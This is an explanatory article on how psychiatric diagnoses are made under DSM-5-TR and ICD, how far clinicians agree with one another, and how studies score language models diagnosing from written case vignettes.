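# Language models and psychiatric diagnosis: how reliably they diagnose from written cases, and how they handle comorbidity

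## How is a psychiatric diagnosis made, and what is a language model asked to do?

A psychiatric diagnosis is a clinician's judgement that a person's symptoms, history and circumstances fit one or more of the mental disorders in an official classification. The two main classifications are the DSM-5-TR, the 2022 text revision of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and the ICD, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which has a chapter on mental disorders.

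Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have been giving language models written accounts of patients and checking whether the models' diagnoses are correct. A language model is a program that has learned to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large amount of it, and that its developers have then trained to follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model that produces intermediate text before its final answer. Psychiatry seems unusually well suited to these programs because so much of its evidence is already in words.

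Psychiatric diagnosis relies on what patients report and what other people observe, partly because most mental disorders have no laboratory test or scan to confirm them. A doctor who suspects diabetes can measure blood sugar, but among the disorders in the DSM, narcolepsy is one of the few with a comparable test. Psychiatrists order tests mainly to look for other causes, such as an underactive thyroid, which can bring on low mood and fatigue. The lack of confirming tests also makes it hard to evaluate a diagnostician, human or machine. *MENTALBENCH* (2026), which presents a large set of psychiatric test cases built by a South Korean team, lists the lack of objective biomarkers among the reasons good test data are scarce.

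### The criteria for a major depressive episode

The DSM provides rules for diagnosis rather than a test, and its rules for depression are fairly typical. UpToDate, a reference service for doctors, reprints them in *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) as five criteria, labeled A to E.

Criterion A requires at least five of these nine symptoms within the same two weeks: depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a marked change in weight or appetite, sleeping too little or too much, agitation or slowness that others can see, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt, trouble thinking or deciding, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. At least one must be depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. The symptoms must be a change from how the patient was before, and most must be present nearly every day. A clinician does not count symptoms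 that clearly come from another medical condition.

Patients can meet this rule in 227 ways. There are 256 combinations of five or more symptoms out of nine, but 29 of them include neither depressed mood nor loss of interest. Two patients with the same diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. Some other disorders allow even more combinations. Reed's *Development and Innovation in the ICD-11 Chapter* cites a count of 636,120 symptom combinations that satisfy the DSM-5 criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

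Under criterion B, the symptoms must cause significant distress or interfere with work, social life or another important part of life. Criteria C, D and E exclude a diagnosis when something else better explains the symptoms. Under C, the episode must not be the physiological effect of a substance or another medical condition. Criteria A, B and C together define the episode, while D and E help determine which disorder it belongs to. Under D, schizophrenia or a related psychotic disorder must not better explain the episode. Under E, the patient must never have had a manic or hypomanic episode, unless a substance or a medical condition caused it.

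Suppose a teacher has felt empty most of the day for three weeks. She sleeps four hours a night, has no appetite, is exhausted and cannot follow the books she teaches. That is five symptoms, one of them depressed mood, and she has stopped going to work. So far this is a major depressive episode. Now add one sentence to her story:

- The symptoms began a few days after she started a high dose of steroids. Criterion C now points to the medication.
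- Two years ago she spent ten days hardly sleeping, full of energy, and emptied her savings account. Criterion E now points to bipolar disorder.
- For two years she has believed that her neighbours broadcast her thoughts. Criterion D now raises schizophrenia and its relatives.

The five symptoms are the same in all three cases, so anyone who diagnoses by resemblance ("this sounds like depression") gets all three wrong. Criterion E is the hardest of the three to judge from a written case because it covers the patient's whole life, and a narrative that never mentions mania doesn't show whether the patient has ever had it.

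Rules of this sort take up a large part of the manual. *MENTALBENCH* turned the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders into a structured map, with a psychiatrist checking the logic. The map has 84 symptoms and 87 entries for telling one disorder from another. Exclusion rules also affect how many diagnoses a patient receives. According to a list of DSM-5-TR revisions on PsychiatryOnline, a depressive episode that is part of schizoaffective disorder does not warrant its own diagnosis, but one on top of schizophrenia may. Having two or more diagnoses is called comorbidity.

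Diagnosis still requires clinical judgement. Sadness, poor sleep and poor appetite are normal after a bereavement or some other heavy loss, so a symptom count cannot show whether the person is also having a depressive episode. Under DSM-5-TR, the clinician must decide that from the person's history and culture.

### Where the DSM and the ICD part ways

The same patient can receive a different diagnosis under the DSM than under the ICD. The ICD-11 came into effect for health reporting in January 2022, but some health systems still collect data in ICD-10 codes, so three sets of rules are in use.

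ICD-10 requires only four of ten symptoms for a depressive episode, including two of the core symptoms of depressed mood, loss of interest and fatigue. ICD-11 raised the number to five, as in the DSM, but kept a list of ten. It has one more symptom than the DSM's list, hopelessness, which DSM-5-TR treats as one way a patient may describe depressed mood and does not count separately. So a patient with depressed mood, fatigue, poor sleep and poor appetite has a depressive episode under ICD-10 but is one symptom short under the other two. If the patient is also hopeless, they meet the threshold in ICD-11 but not in DSM-5-TR.

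The DSM and ICD-11 differ more on schizophrenia, which requires at least one month of symptoms in ICD-11 and at least six months of illness in the DSM, according to Neurotorium's teaching slides, *DSM versus ICD convergences and divergences*. Someone who has heard voices and held delusions for four months would be diagnosed with schizophreniform disorder under the DSM. ICD-11 has no such category, and Neurotorium notes that the usual diagnosis there would be schizophrenia or a less specific psychotic disorder.

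Some diagnoses exist in ICD-11 or the DSM but not both. ICD-11 has complex PTSD, for people who have PTSD symptoms after prolonged or repeated trauma and also have lasting trouble with their emotions, self-worth and relationships. The DSM has no separate diagnosis for them. The DSM combines long-lasting major depression and dysthymia (a milder chronic low mood) into persistent depressive disorder, while ICD-11 keeps them separate.

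The rules also change over time. *Impact of the DSM-IV to DSM-5 Changes on the National Survey* (2016), from the US government's mental health agency, SAMHSA, shows that DSM-IV generally ruled out a depressive episode in the first two months after a death, unless the symptoms were especially severe. DSM-5 dropped this rule. ICD-11 allows the diagnosis in bereaved people but sets a higher threshold, requiring symptoms that last at least a month and at least one that is unlikely in ordinary grief.

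Differences between diagnostic classifications make language models harder to score. A model that answers "schizophrenia" for a patient with four months of psychosis may be right under ICD-11 and wrong under the DSM. A textbook case from 2000 may include an answer about grief that was correct then but no longer is. Unless the instruction names the classification and the scorer uses the same one, some answers will be marked wrong only because the classifications differ.

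The two also differ in style. Reed, who worked on the ICD-11 revision, describes its requirements as deliberately more flexible, with symptom counts and exact durations only where the evidence supports them. This leaves more room for clinical judgement and cultural differences, but gives a scorer fewer exact criteria to check an answer against.

### What a clinician gathers, and what reaches the page

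Applying diagnostic criteria requires facts about the patient. The American Psychiatric Association's *Practice Guideline for the Psychiatric Evaluation of Adults* (2006) centres the evaluation on an interview with the patient, supplemented by medical records, a physical examination, tests and information from relatives. The evaluation may take several meetings. The table lists its main parts and what remains of each in a case narrative, the written account that a language model receives.

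| Part of the assessment | What the clinician gets | What survives in a case narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Answers to questions of the clinician's choosing, each of which can prompt the next | The answers the writer kept; no new questions |
| History: earlier episodes and treatment, drugs and alcohol, illnesses, family, upbringing, work | A timeline, often pieced together over several conversations | Usually the best-preserved part, in condensed form |
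| Mental status examination | A structured observation of appearance, speech, mood, thought, perception and insight | The clinician's description; largely missing if the patient wrote the account |
| Informants and records | Relatives, friends, earlier clinicians, old notes | Only what the writer included |
| Physical examination and tests | Findings, and the option of ordering more | Findings, sometimes; no option of ordering more |
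| Manner of answering | Hesitation, discomfort, signs that the patient is playing symptoms up or down | Very little |
| Follow-up | The course of the illness and the response to treatment | Nothing, unless the account covers a long period |

Some of these losses bear directly on the exclusion rules. Patients tend to understate how much they drink or use drugs, so the American Psychiatric Association advised clinicians in 2006 to ask about it several times in different ways and, where possible, to check with the family. A written case gives only one version of the patient's use. The 2016 successor to that guidance, the association's *Practice Guidelines for the Psychiatric Evaluation of Adults, Third Edition*, gives the example of a patient who trembles during the interview, which might prompt the clinician to ask about anxiety or alcohol withdrawal. A written case includes the tremor only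 if someone recorded it.

A clinician's narrative already contains much of the diagnostic work. To write "She denies any past period of elevated mood," the clinician had to consider bipolar disorder, ask about it, and believe the answer. A model that reads this line and concludes "major depressive disorder" has done only the last step of the diagnosis. A patient's own account contains few such lines, so it is harder to diagnose from, but it is probably closer to what people type when they describe their troubles to a chatbot.

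No one knows how much diagnostic accuracy is lost when a written case leaves out parts of the full assessment. The 2016 guidelines recommend reviewing symptoms, trauma and past treatment with every new patient, but they rate the strength of the supporting research as low, and at the time no prospective study had tested whether these reviews improve diagnostic accuracy. The case for the full assessment rests on expert consensus and common sense, which are a decent basis for recommending it but not for estimating how much to lower a model's score on written cases.

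### The usual test

A researcher gives the model a written case and an instruction, such as to list every DSM-5-TR diagnosis whose criteria the patient meets. The researcher or a second program then compares the model's answer with the reference diagnosis, which the study treats as correct. For a vignette (a short case written for teaching or testing), the reference is the diagnosis the writer had in mind. For a hospital record, it is usually the one the treating clinician entered. A vignette's writer can build the case around the diagnosis and leave out details that don't fit, whereas a real patient's symptoms aren't selected to match a diagnosis.

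Researchers used written cases to study diagnosis before language models existed. To test the ICD-11, they drew on a network of more than 18,500 clinicians in 163 countries, randomly assigned participants to use the new manual or the old one, and had them diagnose standardised vignettes. According to Reed, the vignettes varied in ways that brought out particular diagnostic difficulties, so researchers could tell from a wrong answer which part of the guidance was confusing. Those studies tested the manual, whereas the newer ones test the language model reading the vignettes.

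Many studies of diagnosis by language models don't use vignettes. Lokadjaja, Kho and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, screened 3,121 papers and kept 41, of which 31 concerned diagnosis. Only seven of the 31 used vignettes. The others used medical exam questions, clinical data, personal messages and diaries, or social media posts, and often the task was to detect one condition, such as depression, rather than to choose among all conditions. Of the 41 studies, 13 compared the model's output with clinicians' assessments of real patients. The most common models were OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-3.5, released in 2022. The review excluded preprints, synthetic cases and journals below the top quarter of their field, and its search ended in October 2025, so it misses a good deal of newer work.

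The answer format matters too. In *MENTALBENCH* the model picks from four options, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and the model never has to name a disorder without seeing it listed. Writing an open list of diagnoses is harder and closer to what a clinician does, but it needs more careful scoring.

### Scoring a list of diagnoses

When the reference is a single diagnosis, a study can simply count how often the model names it. Once patients have several diagnoses and models give several answers, two measures are needed:

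Sensitivity = correct diagnoses the model gives ÷ all reference diagnoses

Positive predictive value (PPV) = correct diagnoses the model gives ÷ all diagnoses the model gives

Suppose a patient's reference diagnoses are major depressive disorder and alcohol use disorder, and the model lists major depressive disorder, generalised anxiety disorder, PTSD and insomnia disorder. Sensitivity is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%, because the model found one of the two reference disorders. PPV is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%, because only one of the model's four diagnoses is in the reference.

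Either number is easy to inflate on its own. If the model had listed only major depressive disorder, its sensitivity would still have been 50%, but its PPV would have been 100%. If it had listed ten disorders, including both correct ones, its sensitivity would have been 100% and its PPV 20%. A study that counts an answer as correct whenever the reference diagnosis appears anywhere in the list measures sensitivity, so it rewards long lists. A model that declines to diagnose has a sensitivity of zero and an undefined PPV, because calculating PPV means dividing by the number of diagnoses listed.

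Specificity, the share of absent disorders that the model correctly leaves out, is nearly useless for this purpose. If a manual had 200 disorders, the model in the example would have left out 195 of the 198 that the patient does not have. Its specificity would be 98%, even though three of its four diagnoses were wrong.

The PPV for a group of patients also depends on how it is averaged. If a second patient has one reference diagnosis and the model gives only that diagnosis, pooling both patients' diagnoses gives a PPV of 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. Averaging the two patients' PPVs, 25% and 100%, gives 62.5%. Both methods are legitimate, but PPVs from studies that use different methods cannot be compared directly.

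Both measures also treat the reference diagnosis as correct. If the treating psychiatrist missed an anxiety disorder and a model identifies it, the model's diagnosis counts as a false positive and lowers its PPV. How often this happens depends on the quality of the reference diagnosis. Psychiatrists who assess the same patient do not always agree, and researchers measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce.

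## How far do psychiatrists agree with one another?

A diagnosis is reliable if two clinicians who assess the same patient usually agree on whether the patient has it. Separately, a diagnosis is valid if it identifies a real condition, so that the people who have it share more than the symptoms used to diagnose them. Psychiatrists look for evidence of validity in a common course of illness, a similar response to treatment, clustering in families and shared laboratory findings.

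A diagnosis can be reliable without being valid. Doctors with thermometers would agree almost perfectly about who has "fever disease", but their patients would include people with flu, malaria and infected wounds. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013), which reports tests of the DSM-5 diagnoses done before the manual was published, also uses fever as an example. It adds that a diagnosis cannot be valid unless it is reliable. If clinicians cannot agree on who has a disorder, the people diagnosed with it will be a mixed group, so we should not expect them to share a cause or respond to the same treatment.

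### Calculating kappa

Two clinicians who diagnosed at random would still agree some of the time, so Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians each assess the same 100 patients for depression. Each diagnoses it in 30 patients, but only 15 of those are the same people, so each clinician confirms only half of the other's diagnoses. They also agree that 55 patients do not have it, which brings their overall agreement to 70%. By chance, both would say yes 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both would say no 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.29.

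Kappa also depends on how common the disorder is. If two clinicians agree on 90% of patients and each diagnoses the disorder in half of them, kappa is 0.80. If each diagnoses it in only a tenth of them, the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44, because two clinicians who mostly say no will often agree by chance. So a disorder can have a higher kappa in a specialist clinic, where many patients have it, than in a general one, even if the clinicians are equally careful in both.

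### From New York and London to the DSM-5

The best-known evidence of disagreement is the US–UK Diagnostic Project, which John Cooper and colleagues described in *Psychiatric Diagnosis in New York and London* (1972). American hospitals diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones, which diagnosed more mood disorders. To check whether the patients differed, the project's psychiatrists interviewed newly admitted patients in both cities using the same method, and most of the difference in diagnoses disappeared. The project also showed the same videotaped interviews to psychiatrists in both countries, and the Americans still diagnosed schizophrenia more readily. Even if psychiatrists within each country agreed well with one another, those in at least one country would have been wrong.

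Two years later Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss reanalysed the earlier reliability studies and found kappas of 0.57 for schizophrenia, 0.41 for mood disorders and 0.45 for anxiety, all below the 0.7 they considered satisfactory. In response, the DSM-III of 1980 set out explicit criteria of the kind now in use, and its field trials found an overall kappa of 0.72 for the main clinical disorders. Many psychiatrists thought the problem was largely solved.

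The DSM-5 field trials suggested otherwise. Regier and colleagues recruited patients at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada, seven for adults. They oversampled patients with less common disorders and corrected for this in the analysis. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, without knowing of any previous diagnosis. Both interviewed as they usually would, then went through a computerised checklist of criteria. Unlike many earlier trials, these included patients with several disorders or an unclear presentation.

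Among adults, the pooled kappa was 0.67 for PTSD, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.40 for alcohol use disorder (at one site), 0.28 for major depressive disorder and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. For mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, a proposed new diagnosis, agreement was no better than chance. Agreement also varied a good deal by site. For example, the kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio.

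The figure for depression is the most troubling because the diagnosis is so common. The criteria had not changed from DSM-IV, so new wording cannot explain it. Regier and colleagues attribute it to the variety of patients who meet the criteria and to the other disorders many of them have.

Regier and colleagues called kappas from 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and from 0.60 to 0.79 "very good". *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2012), a letter written before the DSM-5 trial results came out, objected to such a lenient scale, noting that a study of children's skin lesions had described its own kappas of about 0.4 as "poor". The labels do seem too lenient. But the DSM-5 trials were also a harsher test than most earlier trials, so their figures are not good evidence that psychiatrists had become worse at agreeing.

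### Why the ICD-11 study found more agreement

The World Health Organization's field study for ICD-11 produced much higher kappas. In *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses* (Reed, Sharan and colleagues, 2018), 339 clinicians assessed 1,806 adult patients at 28 centres in 13 countries. As in the DSM-5 trials, the clinicians had no interview script. The table compares the two sets of results with those for DSM-III.

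| Diagnosis | DSM-III trials, 1980 | DSM-5 trials, 2013 | ICD-11 study, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.83 (all mood disorders together) | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Depression | In the same group as bipolar disorder | 0.28 | 0.64 (single episode), 0.74 (recurrent) |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.72 (all anxiety disorders together) | 0.20 | 0.62 |
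| PTSD | – | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Alcohol use disorder | – | 0.40 | – |

The main difference is that the two ICD-11 clinicians saw the patient together. One interviewed the patient while the other observed and could ask further questions at the end. Each then made a diagnosis independently, but both had heard the same answers. In the DSM-5 trials, the second clinician might ask different questions, and the patient might remember more, conceal more or feel better at the second interview. Psychiatric News, the American Psychiatric Association's newspaper, said in 2012 that studies in which raters review the same material at the same time are likely to inflate reliability for this reason.

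Reed and colleagues chose their design to test whether the new guidelines were clear. Differences between two interviews would have made this harder to judge. They describe the DSM-5 design as arguably a test of psychiatric diagnosis in general rather than of a particular manual, and they say that the two sets of figures are not comparable. For a patient wondering whether a second psychiatrist would give the same diagnosis, the DSM-5 figures are more relevant.

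The DSM-III field trials had other advantages. For about a third of the patients, both clinicians rated the same interview. The trials also reported agreement on groups of disorders, so two clinicians who disagreed about which anxiety disorder a patient had could still count as agreeing.

PTSD is the exception, with a lower kappa in the ICD-11 study than in the DSM-5 trials despite the easier design. The DSM-5 trials tested it at two sites that served military veterans, where nearly half the patients had it. The ICD-11 study had only 51 diagnoses of PTSD among its 1,806 patients, so its estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.64), and the rarity of the diagnosis would tend to lower kappa. ICD-11 also has a separate diagnosis of complex PTSD, so clinicians who agree about the trauma can still differ over which of the two diagnoses applies.

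### Where the disagreement comes from

Two psychiatrists can disagree about a patient because they have different information, interpret the same information differently, or apply the diagnostic criteria differently. Suppose a man sees two psychiatrists a week apart. He tells only one of them that he drinks a bottle of wine every night. He tells both that he sometimes hears his name called as he falls asleep, which one records as a hallucination and the other regards as a normal experience. Both conclude that he has been low, anxious and sleepless since an assault, but one diagnoses PTSD and depression, while the other thinks that PTSD accounts for all of these symptoms.

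Regier and colleagues think comorbidity explains much of the disagreement at their Houston site, where few patients had only one disorder. If one clinician diagnoses PTSD, depression, alcohol use disorder and generalised anxiety disorder, and another diagnoses only PTSD, they agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three. The Houston kappas fit that pattern, at 0.69 for PTSD, 0.40 for alcohol use disorder and 0.25 for depression.

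Standardising the interview helps reduce the first kind of difference, since every clinician asks the same questions, but it helps less than one might hope. Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, pooled 46 studies in which researchers gave structured interviews to the same people twice. Researchers often treat these interviews as the gold standard, but the average kappa was 0.69. It was 0.65 for mental disorders other than addictions and only 0.55 for psychotic disorders outside the mood disorders.

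When clinicians all read the same written case, the patient's answers are fixed, the patient cannot change from one day to the next, and no clinician can obtain information that the others lack. Other things being equal, they should therefore agree more than clinicians who interview the patient separately, though they can still interpret the text and apply the criteria differently.

In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (2026), Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues asked 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries to diagnose written cases. Each doctor received one or two of nine cases and chose an ICD-10 diagnosis from a list of 30. Two doctors who read the same case agreed 54.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% expected by chance. The kappa formula gives (0.549 − 0.131) ÷ (1 − 0.131), or 0.48. The study used Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that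 can handle many raters. Agreement was 0.50 among psychiatrists and 0.45 among trainees and other doctors, a difference that was not statistically significant. Years of experience made no significant difference either.

A score of 0.48 is no better than many of the DSM-5 results, although every doctor had identical information. The score depends heavily on which cases the researchers chose, so it does not show that shared information is useless. In one case 94% of doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder, so two doctors picked at random would agree about 88% of the time. In the schizotypal disorder case (a lasting pattern of odd beliefs, perceptions and behaviour), the diagnoses were so scattered that two doctors would agree only about 22% of the time. Four of the nine cases involved schizophrenia or schizotypal disorder, and these were the hardest. Boberg and colleagues regard 0.48 as a likely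 upper bound for routine practice, where doctors also get different information from patients. However, easier cases would have raised the score, and it might also have been higher if the doctors had been told to go through the criteria.

Over all nine cases, 66% of the doctors' answers matched the reference diagnosis, which a panel of specialists had set by consensus. Boberg and colleagues describe the reference as a point of comparison, not a definitive truth. In two cases with a reference diagnosis of schizophrenia, fewer than half of the doctors chose it. In one, 41% diagnosed obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) and 37% schizophrenia. In the other, 45% diagnosed a personality disorder and 43% schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues suggest that the doctors focused too much on a striking feature, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to psychotic symptoms, which take precedence under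 ICD-10's rules.

These doctors are a fairer comparison than the DSM-5 interviewers for a model that diagnoses from text, because they also diagnosed from text. The choice of written cases matters as much for the model as for the doctors.

### What an imperfect reference does to a model's score

Errors in the reference diagnosis lower the score of a good model by an amount that is easy to calculate in a simple case.

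Suppose there are only two possible answers, the reference is right 85% of the time, and the model is right 95% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to be wrong on the cases that the reference gets wrong. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

- Both right: 0.95 × 0.85 = 80.75%
- Both wrong: 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75%
- Total agreement: 81.5%

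If the clinicians' reference diagnoses are right 85% of the time, a perfect model would score 85% against them. A model that is right 95% of the time would score 81.5% if there are two possible answers and its errors are independent of the clinicians'. With more than two possible answers, it would score between 80.75% and 81.5%, because two wrong answers need not match. A reader might conclude that this model is worse than the clinicians, when it makes a third as many mistakes.

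Noise in the reference also makes models look closer in accuracy than they are. A model that is right 85% of the time would score 74.5% against the same reference, so a true gap of ten points between the two models would shrink to seven.

If a disorder is present in half of the patients, and two clinicians are each right with probability *r* and make independent errors, the expected kappa is (2*r* − 1)². At 85% accuracy this is 0.49, close to the DSM-5 result for schizophrenia, so an 85% reference is not a pessimistic assumption. Solving the formula for *r* gives the accuracy of a single clinician's diagnosis from the kappas in the DSM-5 trials, and that accuracy gives the scores to expect from models if that diagnosis were the reference.

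| Diagnosis | Kappa, DSM-5 trials | Implied accuracy of one clinician, and score of a perfect model | Score of a model that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 0.67 | 91% | 87% |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 84% | 81% |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 82% | 78% |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 76% | 74% |

These figures are rough because the share of patients with each disorder was not exactly half, and clinicians may miss a disorder more often than they wrongly diagnose it. The calculation also assumes that there is a fact about whether the patient has the disorder, which is a question of validity. Still, a model that scores 75% against single clinicians' diagnoses of depression could be nearly perfect or mediocre.

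The assumption of independent errors matters most and is probably the least realistic. Suppose the reference gets 150 of 1,000 cases wrong. A second model also gets 150 wrong, including 100 that the reference gets wrong. It agrees with the reference on the 800 cases both get right and the 100 both get wrong, so it scores 90%, although it is right only 85% of the time. The model that is right 95% of the time scores only 81.5%. If the second model made exactly the same 150 mistakes as the reference, it would score 100%.

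In general, with two possible answers:

agreement = 1 − reference's error rate − model's error rate + 2 × share of cases that both get wrong

Language models can pick up clinicians' mistakes because they learn from text that clinicians wrote. If doctors tend to diagnose OCD where the reference panel diagnosed schizophrenia, a model trained on doctors' writing may well do the same. That would lower its score against the panel's diagnoses and raise its score against ordinary hospital records. The case notes can also pass on mistakes. A psychiatrist who believes that a patient has bipolar disorder will tend to record the evidence for it, and a model that reads those notes may repeat the diagnosis even if it is wrong.

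Using several clinicians to set the reference diagnosis helps if their errors are independent. A majority vote of three clinicians, each right 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question, would then be right 94% of the time. But a vote does not remove mistakes that clinicians share. In the case that divided Boberg's doctors between OCD and schizophrenia, a vote of all of them would have chosen OCD. The same limits apply when psychiatrists annotate cases for a benchmark such as Safe-Psych, which tests how models handle missing information.

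Scorers can also disagree when they have to decide whether a model's wording matches the reference diagnosis. In Fong, Carollo and colleagues' *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-Based Large Language Models* (2026), two clinical psychologists made that judgement for 46 psychiatric cases and agreed with a kappa of 0.80. Fong and colleagues also cite the limited agreement among practitioners as a reason to study models as standardised aids, although a model that always gives the same diagnosis can still be wrong.

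### Whose diagnosis should count?

So far the reference has been a clinician's diagnosis with some errors in it, but researchers can also choose between quite different references for the same patients. Tonge and Adams (2026), in *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, tested how that choice affects models that predict depression. They used decision trees, which sort patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, rather than language models, but the problem of choosing a reference is the same.

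The researchers used records of 644,387 adults from a network of American community health centres from 2012 to 2019. All the patients had completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question form on depressive symptoms scored from 0 to 27. They trained one model to predict whether a clinician had entered a code for depression, one to predict a score of 26 or 27, and one to predict both together.

The clinicians' codes often didn't match the patients' answers. About 43% of patients scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for further assessment, but only 19% had a depression code. Even among those who scored 26 or 27, only 44.5% had one. To score that high, a patient must report nearly every symptom nearly every day, and thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days.

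The three models performed about equally badly, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.63 on patients held back for testing. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the label above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the models relied on different features. For the clinicians' codes, the five most influential were an anxiety diagnosis, being White, being unmarried, smoking and being female. For the patients' own reports, race and sex dropped out of the top five, which were younger age, an anxiety diagnosis, being unmarried and two blood pressure readings.

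One explanation is that clinicians are more likely to recognise or record depression in White patients, which would fit earlier research that Tonge and Adams cite on Black patients in doctors' offices. A model that learned from these clinicians' diagnostic codes would reproduce the pattern, and a test that used the same codes as its reference would count those diagnoses as correct.

The patients' answers are also an imperfect standard. The PHQ-9 is a screening questionnaire about the past two weeks, and its score does not account for the exclusion rules, so a high score does not establish major depressive disorder. A missing code may also mean that the doctor spent the appointment on diabetes, or that the patient was already receiving care elsewhere. Neither label comes from a full psychiatric assessment, and requiring both leaves out patients identified by only one.

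## How accurate are language models on written teaching cases?

The reference diagnosis is less doubtful in teaching cases than in hospital records, and recent models name it most of the time. Their exact accuracy is hard to state because it depends heavily on how researchers score the answers. In one study, the same model scored 31% on the same cases under one scoring rule and 100% under another.

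### The early tests

In 2023, Russell Franco D'Souza and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the 100 vignettes in *100 Cases in Psychiatry*, a textbook by Barry Wright and colleagues. *ChatGPT produces accurate psychiatric diagnoses from case vignettes, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes the method. The book follows each vignette with questions about diagnosis and management. Two experienced psychiatrists compared the model's answers with the book's and graded them from A to D. The model got an A on 61 vignettes, a B on 31, a C on eight and a D on none.

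Hedrih reports that no answer in this study contained a diagnostic error, while Fong and colleagues summarise the same study as 61 appropriate answers out of 100. Neither summary gives the model's diagnostic accuracy, because each grade covered treatment as well as diagnosis. The model did better on treatment, and a treatment plan could make the grade higher or lower than the diagnosis alone deserved.

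In *Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy and Treatment Efficacy in Mental Health*, Levkovich (2025) tested models including ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 in May 2024, using only six vignettes but running each one many times. The models were compared with 1,536 health professionals who had answered an earlier survey. ChatGPT-4 identified depression, social phobia and PTSD every time, while the professionals scored 95% on depression. But ChatGPT-4 scored 55% on early schizophrenia and 67% on chronic schizophrenia, where the professionals scored 95%.

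Each percentage comes from repeated runs of a single case. A score of 55% on early schizophrenia means that ChatGPT-4 gave different answers to the same case on different runs, not that it would recognise 55% of patients with early schizophrenia. Levkovich ran each case repeatedly but tested only six cases.

### Models against leading psychiatrists

Schizophrenia and related disorders are useful for comparing models with experts, because experts also find them hard to diagnose. In an early comparison in 2024, Li and colleagues tested GPT-4, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama-2 on the Taiwanese psychiatric licensing examination and on real clinical scenarios in multiple-choice form. GPT-4 came close to the accuracy of expert psychiatrists.

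*Diagnosing schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Raballo, Ravenda and Mira, 2025) tested language models without answer options, using two vignettes from a 2024 study by Urkin and colleagues. One patient was obviously psychotic and the other had a subtler form of illness. Urkin and colleagues had asked leading international psychiatrists for their best diagnosis, and only 33% got both right.

Raballo and colleagues gave the two vignettes to nine models and told them to reason step by step through the symptoms and criteria. The six larger models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, diagnosed both correctly. The three small models recognised the obvious case but diagnosed the subtle one as a depressive disorder.

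Two cases are too few to support Raballo and colleagues' conclusion that the larger models perform at the level of the best third of these psychiatrists. A model that was right on 60% of such cases would get both right 36% of the time. The six larger models also learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent successes.

The reference diagnoses may also be open to dispute. If two thirds of leading psychiatrists miss at least one of two cases, either they are making mistakes or the field does not agree on where the schizophrenia spectrum begins. Raballo was an author of both studies, so the comparison relies on one research group's view of that boundary. The models' answers fit that view, which is mild evidence for it, but the models may simply have been trained on more of the literature that defends it.

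### The tests published in 2026

Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders*, compared GPT-4o, three clinicians (two psychologists and a trainee counsellor) and their own tool, CapyEngine, on 35 case questions from American licensing examinations, 30 for doctors and five for psychologists. CapyEngine uses GPT-3.5 to match a patient's symptoms to a database of DSM-5-TR criteria. The researchers removed the answer options and asked for a list of ten diagnoses. The table gives the share of questions on which the correct diagnosis appeared.

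| | In the first ten | In the first five | In first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Clinicians | 83% | 83% | 57% |
| CapyEngine | 63% | 57% | 49% |

GPT-4o always listed the correct diagnosis, but it put another diagnosis first on about two thirds of the questions. This may understate the model's ability, because the prompt asked for "the top ten potential diagnoses" without explicitly asking for the likeliest first. Clinicians put the correct diagnosis first more often, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance (*p* = 0.05), as one would expect with 35 questions.

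*PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 5,188 items from psychiatric textbooks and casebooks. In 467 of these, the model reads a case history and answers a question about the diagnosis. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then rates how closely the answer matches the book's, from 0 to 100. GPT-5 averaged 88.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its reasoning mode, averaged 89.9. These scores are average similarity ratings, not percentages of correct diagnoses.

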